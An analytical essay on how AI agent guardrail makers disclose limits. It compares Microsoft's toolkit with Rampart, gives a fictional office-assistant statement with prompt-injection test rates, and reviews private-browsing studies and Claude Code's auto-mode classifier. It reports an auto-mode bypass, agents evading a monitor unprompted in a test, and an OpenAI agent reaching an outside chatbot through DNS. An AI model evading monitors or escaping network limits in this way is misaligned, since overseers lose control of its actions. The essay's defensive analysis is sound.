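The most important disclosure is that the policy engine allows every action by default when it has no rules. A developer who forgets to load rules may not notice, because the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". Microsoft deserves credit for publishing this, but it appears ninth on the page, after the product notes, where a firm could easily miss it.

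Rampart is a smaller project that also checks agents' commands and file operations against written rules. In March 2026, its developers published a page on its threat model and limits. The table compares the two pages on the ten elements.

| Element | Microsoft's toolkit | Rampart |
|---|---|---|
| Asset and property | Examples only, such as a customer list | Examples only, such as files and databases |
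| Attacker | Not stated | A confused or manipulated agent, but not a skilled person who already has access to the computer |
| Point of enforcement | Tool calls, access to resources and messages between agents | Commands, file operations and network requests, with the coverage for each way of installing it |
| What it trusts | A warning about missing rules, but no full list | A full list, including the rule files |
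| Promise or best effort | Not stated | Mostly best effort, "a seatbelt, not a roll cage" |
| Miss rate | None | "95%+" of cases caught, with no test |
| Attacks not covered | Clear, with examples | Clear, with examples |
| Behaviour on failure | Refuses on errors, but allows everything if no rules are loaded | Allows everything if its service is unreachable |
| Control for each gap | Yes | For most gaps |
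| What counts as a vulnerability | Not stated | Not defined, but gives an address for reporting flaws that the page does not cover |

Rampart's page is the better model for how to cover the attacker, trust and the reporting of flaws. It also states which version it describes and when it was last reviewed, which Microsoft's page does not. Those details matter for software that changes quickly. Microsoft's toolkit, for example, had reached version 4.1.0 within months of its release, according to *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake.

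Some of the missing information about Microsoft's toolkit is available elsewhere. Microsoft's threat model lists threats, such as a malicious agent that poses as a trusted one, but not what the attacker can do. The draft specification for the policy engine warns that if the agent and the engine run in the same process, a compromised agent might falsify the information the engine uses to make decisions. This is a serious assumption about trust, and a firm would have to read a long technical document to find it.

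The specification is also unclear about what happens when an outside policy service fails. The engine can consult such a service when none of its own rules matches. Microsoft requires the engine to refuse the action if there is an error communicating with the service. But another part of the draft says that if every outside service returns an error, the engine applies its default, which may be to allow the action. Perhaps the first requirement covers a crash and the second covers an error message that the service returns normally. A firm needs to know whether the engine will refuse or allow actions when its policy service goes offline.

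Rampart's developers chose to let commands run unchecked when the service is down, because refusing every command could lock people out of their own computers. That choice is debatable, but the page explains it and recommends monitoring the service, so a bank and a hobbyist can each decide whether the risk is acceptable.

The list of trusted parts reveals a more serious problem, which is that the default installation does not meet Rampart's main assumption. Rampart's guarantees hold only if the attacker cannot change the rule files, but by default the agent runs under the same user account as Rampart and can edit them. The developers disclose both facts and recommend a separate account for serious use. Readers can find the problem by putting these facts together, but a list of features would not show it.

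Neither project provides a usable miss rate. Rampart's "95%+" has no test set, so nobody can repeat the measurement or say what would disprove it. Microsoft's page gives only speed measurements, such as 5 to 50 milliseconds for a checked exchange between agents on different machines. Microsoft's toolkit includes a tool for running simulated attacks, and the company offers a 20-minute tutorial on it. Microsoft could therefore publish results for a standard set of rules, and each customer could then repeat the test with its own rules. A miss rate would be most useful for the patterns that search for personal information in an agent's messages.

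### A statement for the office assistant

The table below compares a complete statement of limits for the office assistant with a vague version of the same claims. The statement covers two controls: a gate that checks each database query and a filter that scans incoming text. It is for version 2.3 of the guardrail, dated 1 December 2026, and all its details, including the test results, are fictional.

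| Element | Vague version | Statement of limits |
|---|---|---|
| Asset and property | "Keeps your customer data safe." | The guardrail protects the confidentiality of customer records in the firm's database. It does not check that the records, or the assistant's answers, are correct. |
| Attacker | "Stops hackers." | An outsider who knows how the guardrail works and can send any number of emails, but has no password or key and no access to the firm's computers. The gate works the same way if the model makes a mistake without any attacker. |
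| Point of enforcement | "Monitors everything the assistant does." | The gate checks every database query that the assistant requests, before the query runs. The filter scans emails and query results before the model reads them. Neither checks chat posts, or queries from other programs. |
| What it trusts | "Secure by design." | The software that runs the assistant, the database, the guardrail's settings file and the two administrators who can edit it. The assistant's own account must not be able to edit that file. |
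| Promise or best effort | "Blocks malicious requests." | Promise: the assistant will never run a query that covers more than one customer. One such query in the database log would refute this. Best effort: the filter withholds text that contains planted instructions. |
| Miss rate | "Industry-leading accuracy." | In November 2026, testers who knew the filter's rules pursued 40 goals with ten emails each. The filter missed 36 of the 400 emails (9%), and at least one email got through for 14 of the 40 goals (35%). It wrongly withheld 12 of 1,000 ordinary emails (1.2%). We will withdraw these figures if a repeat of the test with new emails finds more than 60 misses in 400. |
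| Attacks not covered, and the control for each | "No system is perfect. Use with other security tools." | Looking up customers one at a time: the database allows 50 a day. Private details in a chat post: a clerk approves posts to the delivery channel. A copied database key: the database accepts the key only from the assistant's computer. A compromised chat connector: the network block stops it from reaching other addresses, but not from misusing the chat. Edited settings: a manager receives an alert. Staff who look up single records without a good reason: no control, and the firm accepts this risk. |
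| Behaviour on failure | "Highly reliable." | If the gate stops or has no rules loaded, the assistant cannot query the database. If the filter stops, emails and query results wait until it restarts. |
| What counts as a vulnerability | "Contact support with any concerns." | A query for more than one customer, or any query that runs while the gate is down, is a vulnerability, and we will repair it. An email that gets past the filter is not, but we will add it to the next test. |

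The specific version is several times longer than the vague one, but it fits on about a page, even with separate miss rates for single and repeated attempts and a false refusal rate.

Suppose an outsider's email gets the assistant to look up 30 customers one by one and ask to post their home addresses in the delivery channel, and the clerk approves the post. Under the vague version, the firm could argue that its data was not kept safe, the maker could reply that no system is perfect, and neither would learn what to change. Under the specific version, they could see that the filter missed the email, as it does about 9% of the time in tests, and that the gate worked as stated, because each query covered one customer. The clerk's approval was the control for chat posts, so the firm should start there, perhaps by removing home addresses from posts that do not need them.

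If the assistant had instead fetched all 30 records with one query, the maker would owe the firm a repair.

A specific statement of limits is harder for the maker to publish, because the test must be rerun when the attacks or the model change, and a published 35% looks bad beside a competitor's "industry-leading accuracy". A maker that already knows the figure can at least give it to customers who ask. If the maker has never run the test, it doesn't know how well its product works, which is a more basic problem than how to describe it.

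### Whether publishing limits helps attackers

Attackers can use a published list of a guardrail's gaps to decide what to try. For example, anyone who reads that Microsoft's toolkit allows every action when it has no rules can look for firms that forgot to load them. A maker might reasonably prefer to share the list only with its customers.

Keeping a gap secret delays attackers only briefly when outsiders can examine the product. Microsoft says it learned of three of the gaps on its page from outside organisations: the unchecked documents from Mojar AI, the leftover passwords from Moltbook, and the missing rules from Periculo. Rubinlake notes that independent testers have published 15 ways around the toolkit. An attacker can download the toolkit and experiment for as long as necessary. Products that run only on their maker's servers are harder to study, but an attacker can still send them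 messages and watch the results.

Attackers also need the list less than customers do, because an attacker has to find only one gap, while a customer has to close every gap that matters. A customer can't add a control for a gap it doesn't know about. The office firm, for example, would have no reason to set a daily limit on lookups if the gate's maker had let it believe that the gate prevented bulk theft.

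Microsoft has published its Windows criteria since 2018, partly to set expectations about which flaws it would repair, according to Warfield of its security response team. Microsoft does not promise there to repair UAC bypasses. Attackers can read this, but so can administrators who might otherwise have relied on UAC. In its AI products, Microsoft does not count the extraction of a system prompt, the model's standing instructions, as a vulnerability. A firm that uses such a product should therefore assume that outsiders can read the system prompt and should keep passwords out of it.

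The objection is stronger for details that help an attacker more than a customer, such as a filter's exact patterns. The maker can keep those private and still publish which kinds of attack the filter misses and how often it misses them. The testers should know the patterns, as they do in the office assistant's statement, so that the published rate remains valid if the patterns leak. CloneGuard's page arguably reveals too much, because it names the style of writing that got past the scanner (text that imitates bureaucratic documentation). A customer could plan around the 16.7% without knowing the style.

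Some delay in publishing also makes sense for defects that the maker can repair. Rampart asks people who find a new flaw to report it privately by email, promises to acknowledge the report within 48 hours, and then coordinates publication with the finder. This protects users while the developers work on a fix. Delay makes less sense for a permanent limit, such as a gate that does not read chat posts, because no fix is coming and customers would wait indefinitely for the warning.

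If publishing a limit would put many customers in danger, the product probably has an unsafe default. Microsoft plans to have its toolkit show a warning at startup when no rules are loaded. Refusing every action until somebody loads a rule would also protect firms that ignore warnings, and attackers would gain nothing from reading about that default.

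## Whether stated limits change what users expect, and who carries the remaining risk

A published limit protects people only if it changes what they believe or do. Agent guardrails are too new for much research on this, but browser makers have explained the limits of private browsing to users for years.

A browser's private mode deletes the browsing history, temporary files and cookies (small files that websites use to recognise a visitor) from the user's device when the session ends. This protects users from somebody who uses the device later, but it does not hide their activity from the websites they visit, the internet provider or an employer who runs the network. Most browsers explain part of this on a full page when someone opens a private window, so users are far more likely to see these limits than those of an agent guardrail.

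### Thirteen explanations of private browsing

Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Your Secrets Are Safe*, tested how well browsers' explanations of private mode work. They paid 460 people in the United States to answer questions about an imaginary browser called Onyx. Each person read one of 13 explanations of its private mode. Twelve came from real desktop and mobile browsers, and the thirteenth was a control that promised privacy and safety without details. Participants then judged what would happen in 20 situations and could reopen the explanation at any time. Wu and colleagues scored the 14 situations in which the right answer did not depend on the browser.

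People who read the empty control text averaged 10.4 correct answers out of 14, compared with 11.1 for those who read Chrome's explanation and 11.3 for those who read its previous version. None of the other ten real explanations raised scores significantly above the control group's. Readers of three mobile versions scored slightly lower than the control group, though that could be chance.

Only about 35 people read each explanation, so the study was too small to rule out modest effects. After adjusting for age, gender and similar factors, Wu and colleagues estimated that Chrome's text added 1.07 correct answers, with a standard error of 0.49. The true gain is plausibly between 0.1 and 2 answers. Even this range may be too high, because the study compared twelve texts with one control, and more comparisons make it more likely that a text will look effective by chance.

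One result is more encouraging than the total scores. Readers of the desktop versions of Brave and Firefox were told that their employer and internet provider could still see what they did. Many more readers of the mobile versions, which left this out, got it wrong.

| Mistaken belief | Brave desktop | Brave mobile | Firefox desktop | Firefox mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The internet provider cannot track private browsing | 5.4% | 33.3% | 5.9% | 37.1% |
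| An employer cannot track it on the work network | 13.5% | 50.0% | 17.1% | 45.7% |

People can learn a specific limit if they are told about it, and they may even infer a closely related one. Firefox's desktop text did not mention the government, but only 8.6% of people shown it thought private mode would stop government tracking, compared with 42.9% of those shown the mobile text. Still, about one in seven people shown Brave's desktop text believed private mode would hide them from their employer, even though the text said it would not.

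The explanations corrected only some misconceptions. Across all 13 groups, 56.3% of participants thought Google would not keep searches made in private mode by someone logged in to a Google account. None of the explanations mentioned accounts. And 27.1% thought private mode gave better protection against viruses, although none of the explanations included that claim.

Some accurate statements even created new errors. In the control group, 32.4% wrongly expected the browser to keep a list of files downloaded in private mode, compared with 62.2% of those who read Brave's desktop text and 77.1% of those who read Firefox's. Both texts explain that downloaded files stay on the device, and readers apparently assumed that the list would stay too. Firefox's mobile text advertised "tracking protection", meaning protection from certain trackers on websites, but many readers seem to have thought it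 also protected them from tracking by their employer and the government.

These results suggest that specific statements of limits work better than "no system is perfect". A firm that reads "the gate does not check chat posts" will probably remember that limit. But it may not work out that the gate also does not stop a thief with a copied database key, so the maker has to list that separately.

Using a tool teaches people less about its limits than an explanation would. One participant had tested private mode by searching for something and checking whether Google suggested it later. When it didn't, she concluded that Google had not recorded the search, although it probably had. Users of a guardrail have the same difficulty because they see the actions it blocks but usually not the ones it misses.

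### A fifteen-minute lesson

In *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode* (2020), Abu-Salma and Livshits looked for the reasons behind these mistakes. They interviewed 25 people in London for about 90 minutes each and gave them a seven-question quiz on private mode. The average score was 3.21. After a 15-minute tutorial, the same people took the quiz again with the questions in a different order and averaged 6.31.

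There was no comparison group, and the second quiz came soon after the lesson, so it did not measure how much people remembered a month later. But the large rise from 46% to 90% suggests that people can understand the limits of private mode quite easily, and that a few lines on a screen do not teach most of them enough.

The participants then criticised the explanations in Brave, Chrome and Firefox. Sixteen objected to sentences such as "Chrome won't save the following information", which refer to the user's device but can easily be read as referring to the company's servers. Earlier in the interviews, twelve participants had cited similar wording as their reason for thinking that the browser's maker could not learn what they did. Many also disliked Chrome's warning that activity "might still be visible" to employers and websites, because "might" lets users hope that it isn't.

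Abu-Salma and Livshits recommend opening with what private mode is for and which people it does and does not protect against. They would put the technical explanation of cookies and temporary files later, or hide it until someone asks for it. They were sceptical of Firefox's remedy, a link to a long page of common myths, because they expected few users to have time to read it. Their advice is a reason to put the asset and the attacker at the top of a guardrail's statement of limits. However, they did not test their proposed design, so their study shows what confused readers but not what would have worked better.

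False confidence also changed what people did. Six of the 25 tended to use private mode to visit malicious pages. One said they ignored the browser's warning and opened the page in a private window because it "feels safer". All 19 people who had used private mode had been logged in to Google or YouTube while using it, thinking that their searches would disappear from the company's records. People who overestimate a guardrail could be harmed in a similar way if they give an agent a task or password they would otherwise have withheld. Twenty-five interviews can't show how common such behavior is.

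### The missing experiment on coding agents

The browser studies give little support for expecting developers to read such notices more carefully than the average browser user. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, people with technical jobs or degrees scored about half an answer higher, a difference that could be due to chance. In the London interviews, 17 of the 25 participants counted as technical, but only the three who called themselves security or privacy experts could explain what private mode protects against.

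Little is known about what developers believe about the guardrails on their agents, since the available figures record only behaviour. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either run it with permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. The option that turns off the checks is called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which states the limit about as prominently as possible, and plenty of people still use it. The figures don show how many of them may understand the danger and be working in a disposable virtual machine, and how many may have typed "dangerously" so often that they no longer notice it.

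The familiar notice that AI can make mistakes does not settle the question either, because it is about the agent. A user can accept that the agent makes mistakes and still believe that the guardrail catches them.

A company could test this fairly cheaply by randomly assigning new users to see a general warning, a list of specific gaps or no notice. It could then ask them which of ten attacks the guardrail would stop, and record whether they later turned on a sandbox or moved their passwords. The second measurement matters more, because a developer who knows a guardrail's limits but leaves the same credentials within the agent's reach is no safer than one who doesn't know them.

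### How Anthropic described auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user, is a good example because Anthropic has stated the mode's limits several times. It stated them more clearly in some places than in others.

Anthropic's March 2026 launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, described auto mode as a preview and acknowledged that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intention was ambiguous or if the classifier had too little information about the user's systems. The table compares this announcement with later descriptions.

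| Date in 2026 | Where | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| March | Launch announcement | Reduces risk but "doesn't eliminate it entirely"; use it in isolated environments |
| July | Conference talk | "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" |
| 7 August | Announcement of the new default | No successful attack in 720 attempts; near the end, "does not eliminate risk" |
| Late August | Reply to a bypass report, as the researcher recounts it | A best-effort feature; isolation and network control are the real boundary |
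| 22 October | Update at the top of the August announcement | "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked" |

Cat Wu of the Claude Code team made the July remark in a conversation that Willison (2026) published as an edited transcript, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. In the same answer, Wu said that auto mode was much safer than the average human reviewer for the main risks, such as prompt injection and stolen data. Anthropic had evidence for that more modest comparison, but people will repeat the phrase "pretty much mitigated every attack" instead.

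In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In the announcement, it recommended that users still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but it did not repeat the March advice to work in an isolated environment. Thariq Shihipar, also of Anthropic, joked on Twitter that the team should have called it "defeating the lethal trifecta". The "lethal trifecta" is Willison's name for the office assistant's risky combination of private data, untrusted text and an outside channel.

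On 26 August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that a series of individually ordinary steps could lead Claude Code to run an attacker's program in auto mode. This happened in three of five runs of the main version. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley relays Rehberger's account that Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", meaning it did not treat the finding as a vulnerability to repair. This account is second-hand, so the exact words may not be Anthropic's.

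Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about the limits of auto mode. Anthropic warns on the permission modes page that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. But on the configuration page, it writes that the classifier "blocks anything irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment". Taken literally, this means the classifier catches every such action, which no classifier could do, and Anthropic's own tests had already found misses of this kind. The wording in the August announcement, "targeted at blocking" such actions, is better because it describes an aim rather than a result.

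Anthropic has described another control in two ways. In one version of its security documentation, Anthropic calls the rule against writing outside the project folder "a clear security boundary". In another, it explains that this boundary is only a permission prompt, so a command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can. The second version is much more useful because Anthropic tells developers there what would break the protection, and directs anyone who wants a firmer limit to the sandbox.

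It is unclear how many users ever read these warnings. Claude Code shows a notice once, when a terminal session first starts in auto mode by default, with a link to the page on permission modes. In the code editor VS Code, the notice is a card that stays until the user dismisses it. Browser users see the actual limits on a full page and, on the evidence above, still misunderstand many of them, while Claude Code users have to follow a link and find the warning in a long technical page.

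### What a default and a headline number communicate

In March, users had to seek out auto mode and switch it on with a command. Since August, most new users have started in auto mode by default, and they could naturally assume that the maker considers it safe for ordinary work without further preparation.

Anthropic could reply that it does roughly think this, and that the old default was worse because the paid testers who approved commands by hand caught far fewer dangerous ones than the classifier did. This is a good argument for the change, but the new default may still give people the wrong idea. The evidence supports the claim that it is safer than approving everything by reflex, and a user who has never read the evidence may simply assume it is safe.

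The default settings also follow only part of Anthropic's original advice. In March, Anthropic recommended using auto mode together with isolation. Auto mode is now on by default, but users still have to turn on the sandbox themselves, which is the more laborious part. In its engineering article on auto mode, Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because every new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the wider computer breaks the isolation.

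Sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, start in manual mode instead of the default auto mode. Scripts that run Claude Code unattended also start in manual mode unless the developer chooses otherwise, and in those runs Claude Code refuses any action that would need approval. Enterprise customers had extra time to review the change to the default. Anthropic evidently thinks some settings call for a deliberate decision before auto mode is used, but an individual subscriber is unlikely to learn that from the product.

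The zero in 720 attempts is harder to correct than the default, because readers can remember a zero much more easily than the conditions of a test. It was true of the attacks that the testers tried, and Rehberger's was not one of them, so the two results do not conflict. Crosley reports that Rehberger found it inconsistent to advertise the zero and then treat a working attack as out of scope. Crosley thinks the out-of-scope reply was the honest part, and that Anthropic should never have marketed the number as a property of the product. That criticism is slightly unfair to the August announcement, which does attribute the result to one outside evaluation and describes how the testers ran it.

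A sentence such as "does not guarantee safety" does little to undo this, because it doesn't contradict the number. A reader can believe both and conclude that failure is possible but too rare to plan for. A useful correction must give the reader a reason to expect a different number. For example, Anthropic could write beside the zero that the testers had not designed their attacks against auto mode, and that a researcher who did so succeeded in three of five runs. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a determined attacker's success rate isn't close to zero.

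### When a stated limit becomes a reason not to repair

A maker that declares a control best effort can respond to every bypass by pointing to that declaration. Rehberger's report shows why this response is both reasonable and worrying.

According to Crosley, Anthropic's reason is that nobody should expect a classifier to catch a determined attack built from steps that each look harmless. Anthropic held this position before the report. In May, three months earlier, it wrote that the purpose of its sandboxes, virtual machines and network controls was "to set a hard boundary" on what an agent can reach. The limit is also real. Crosley cites EvasionBench, a September 2026 test with 50 tasks that each require an operation that a monitor forbids. Agents that knew about the monitor got around it, without being asked to, in up to 88% of cases when they had three attempts. A maker could not keep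 a promise to fix every miss by a classifier.

It is worrying that the maker chooses the category, because some categories carry no obligation to fix a finding or tell customers about it. Microsoft, for example, gave bypasses of User Account Control, the Windows consent prompt, a lower priority after it had stopped calling the prompt a boundary.

Within a week of Rehberger's article, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code whose auto mode no longer automatically approves certain attempts to collect cloud credentials, get around network limits or reach other customers' systems. The same version asks the user before the agent first reads a file outside the project folder. Anthropic did not link these changes to the report, and Crosley warns against assuming that they would have stopped the attack. The release also fixed an ordinary defect with a correct behaviour that anyone could check: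 the sandbox had failed to block a forbidden web address written in a slightly different form.

A customer can judge whether a vendor is using a stated limit as an excuse by looking at the alternative the vendor offers. The vendor should provide another control that covers the gap, fix flaws in that control, and let customers use it without giving up the product's main benefits. Auto mode does well on the first two criteria. The third is doubtful for developers whose agents need the network all day, who are also the most likely to rely on the classifier.

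Even the recommended boundary has openings. Crosley describes a September incident in which an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses by name. OpenAI responded by improving detection and adding blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access, rather than answering that its monitoring was only best effort. Crosley also cites the cryptographer Matthew Green, who objects that sandboxes are "only a very small part of the solution" when an agent needs outside information to be useful, because something still has to check what passes through the permitted opening.

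### Responsibility for actions that nobody approved

Under the heading "User responsibility", Anthropic's *How we approach security* tells users, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." This made sense when Claude Code asked before almost everything it did. In auto mode, the classifier reviews most actions without the user seeing a proposal. The sentence does not settle who is responsible when the classifier allows a harmful command that the user never saw.

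Other parts of the same page are clearer. Anthropic reviews outside connectors before listing them in its directory but does not audit their security, so customers bear the risk of the connectors they choose. Customers who run Claude Code's web sessions on their own servers are responsible for isolation, network limits and credentials. These divisions are reasonable because customers control those things. Anthropic also notes that "no system is completely immune to all attacks" and advises using virtual machines to run scripts, especially scripts that interact with outside web services.

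It makes sense to give each risk to whoever can reduce it most easily. A developer can keep a company's cloud keys off the machine where the agent works. Only Anthropic can retrain the classifier, change the default or decide what the first notice contains. Making users responsible for actions they don't see does not make those actions less likely. A bank's security department can perhaps reduce the risk by testing the product and adding its own controls, but a student with a Pro subscription can't.

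Users may also have to deal with the damage themselves. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode refused the command. A classifier that detects destructive actions can easily misclassify an emergency clean-up as one. None of the descriptions in the table would lead a user to expect this, which matters to anyone who leaves an agent running overnight and assumes it will handle problems by itself. Willison concludes that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent when an attacker might take an interest.

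### What the law requires makers to disclose

Laws are gradually beginning to bear on voluntary statements of limits, mostly in the European Union. The EU's AI Act puts the most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, which it defines mainly by how they are used. A system that ranks job applicants, like the CV scorer that a hidden line of text could fool, counts as high-risk, but a coding agent or an assistant that answers questions about parcels normally does not.

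Article 13 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, its tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. Article 15 requires those levels to be appropriate and the system to be protected against outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. A provider therefore can't satisfy the Act merely by disclosing that its system is easy to attack. The EU moved to postpone the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

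The Cyber Resilience Act is more likely to matter for agent guardrails because it covers software products whether or not they use AI. Annex II requires makers to tell users, among other things, the product's intended purpose and security properties, where to report vulnerabilities, when security support ends, and any known or foreseeable circumstance that may create a significant cybersecurity risk. The last item extends to foreseeable misuse, which arguably includes relying on a best-effort filter to stop every attack. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026.

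This Act also limits what a label can achieve. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, with no exception for features that the maker calls best effort. It also requires products to be secure in their default configuration. Whether a classifier's failure to recognise one attack counts as a vulnerability under this definition is an open question. Regulators may well decide that no classifier could meet such a standard, but the answer will not depend only on how the maker classified the report.

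In the United States, the main constraint is the general ban on deceptive business claims, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. In November 2024 the FTC brought a case against Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-based scanners that screen people for weapons at places such as schools. According to the complaint, Evolv advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings, but they missed some weapons and flagged ordinary school items. At one school, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. The settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about what its scanners can detect and how often they give false alarms, and it let some schools cancel their contracts.

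The order binds only Evolv, but the same ban applies to anyone who sells a guardrail in the United States. A vendor needs evidence for its claims, and under the FTC's long-standing advertising guidance, a disclosure can qualify a claim but can't correct a false one. A vendor that advertises a product as stopping every attack therefore can't rely on a limitations page to make the advertisement true. But the FTC usually acts only after the claims have circulated for some time, and by then customers have already relied on them.
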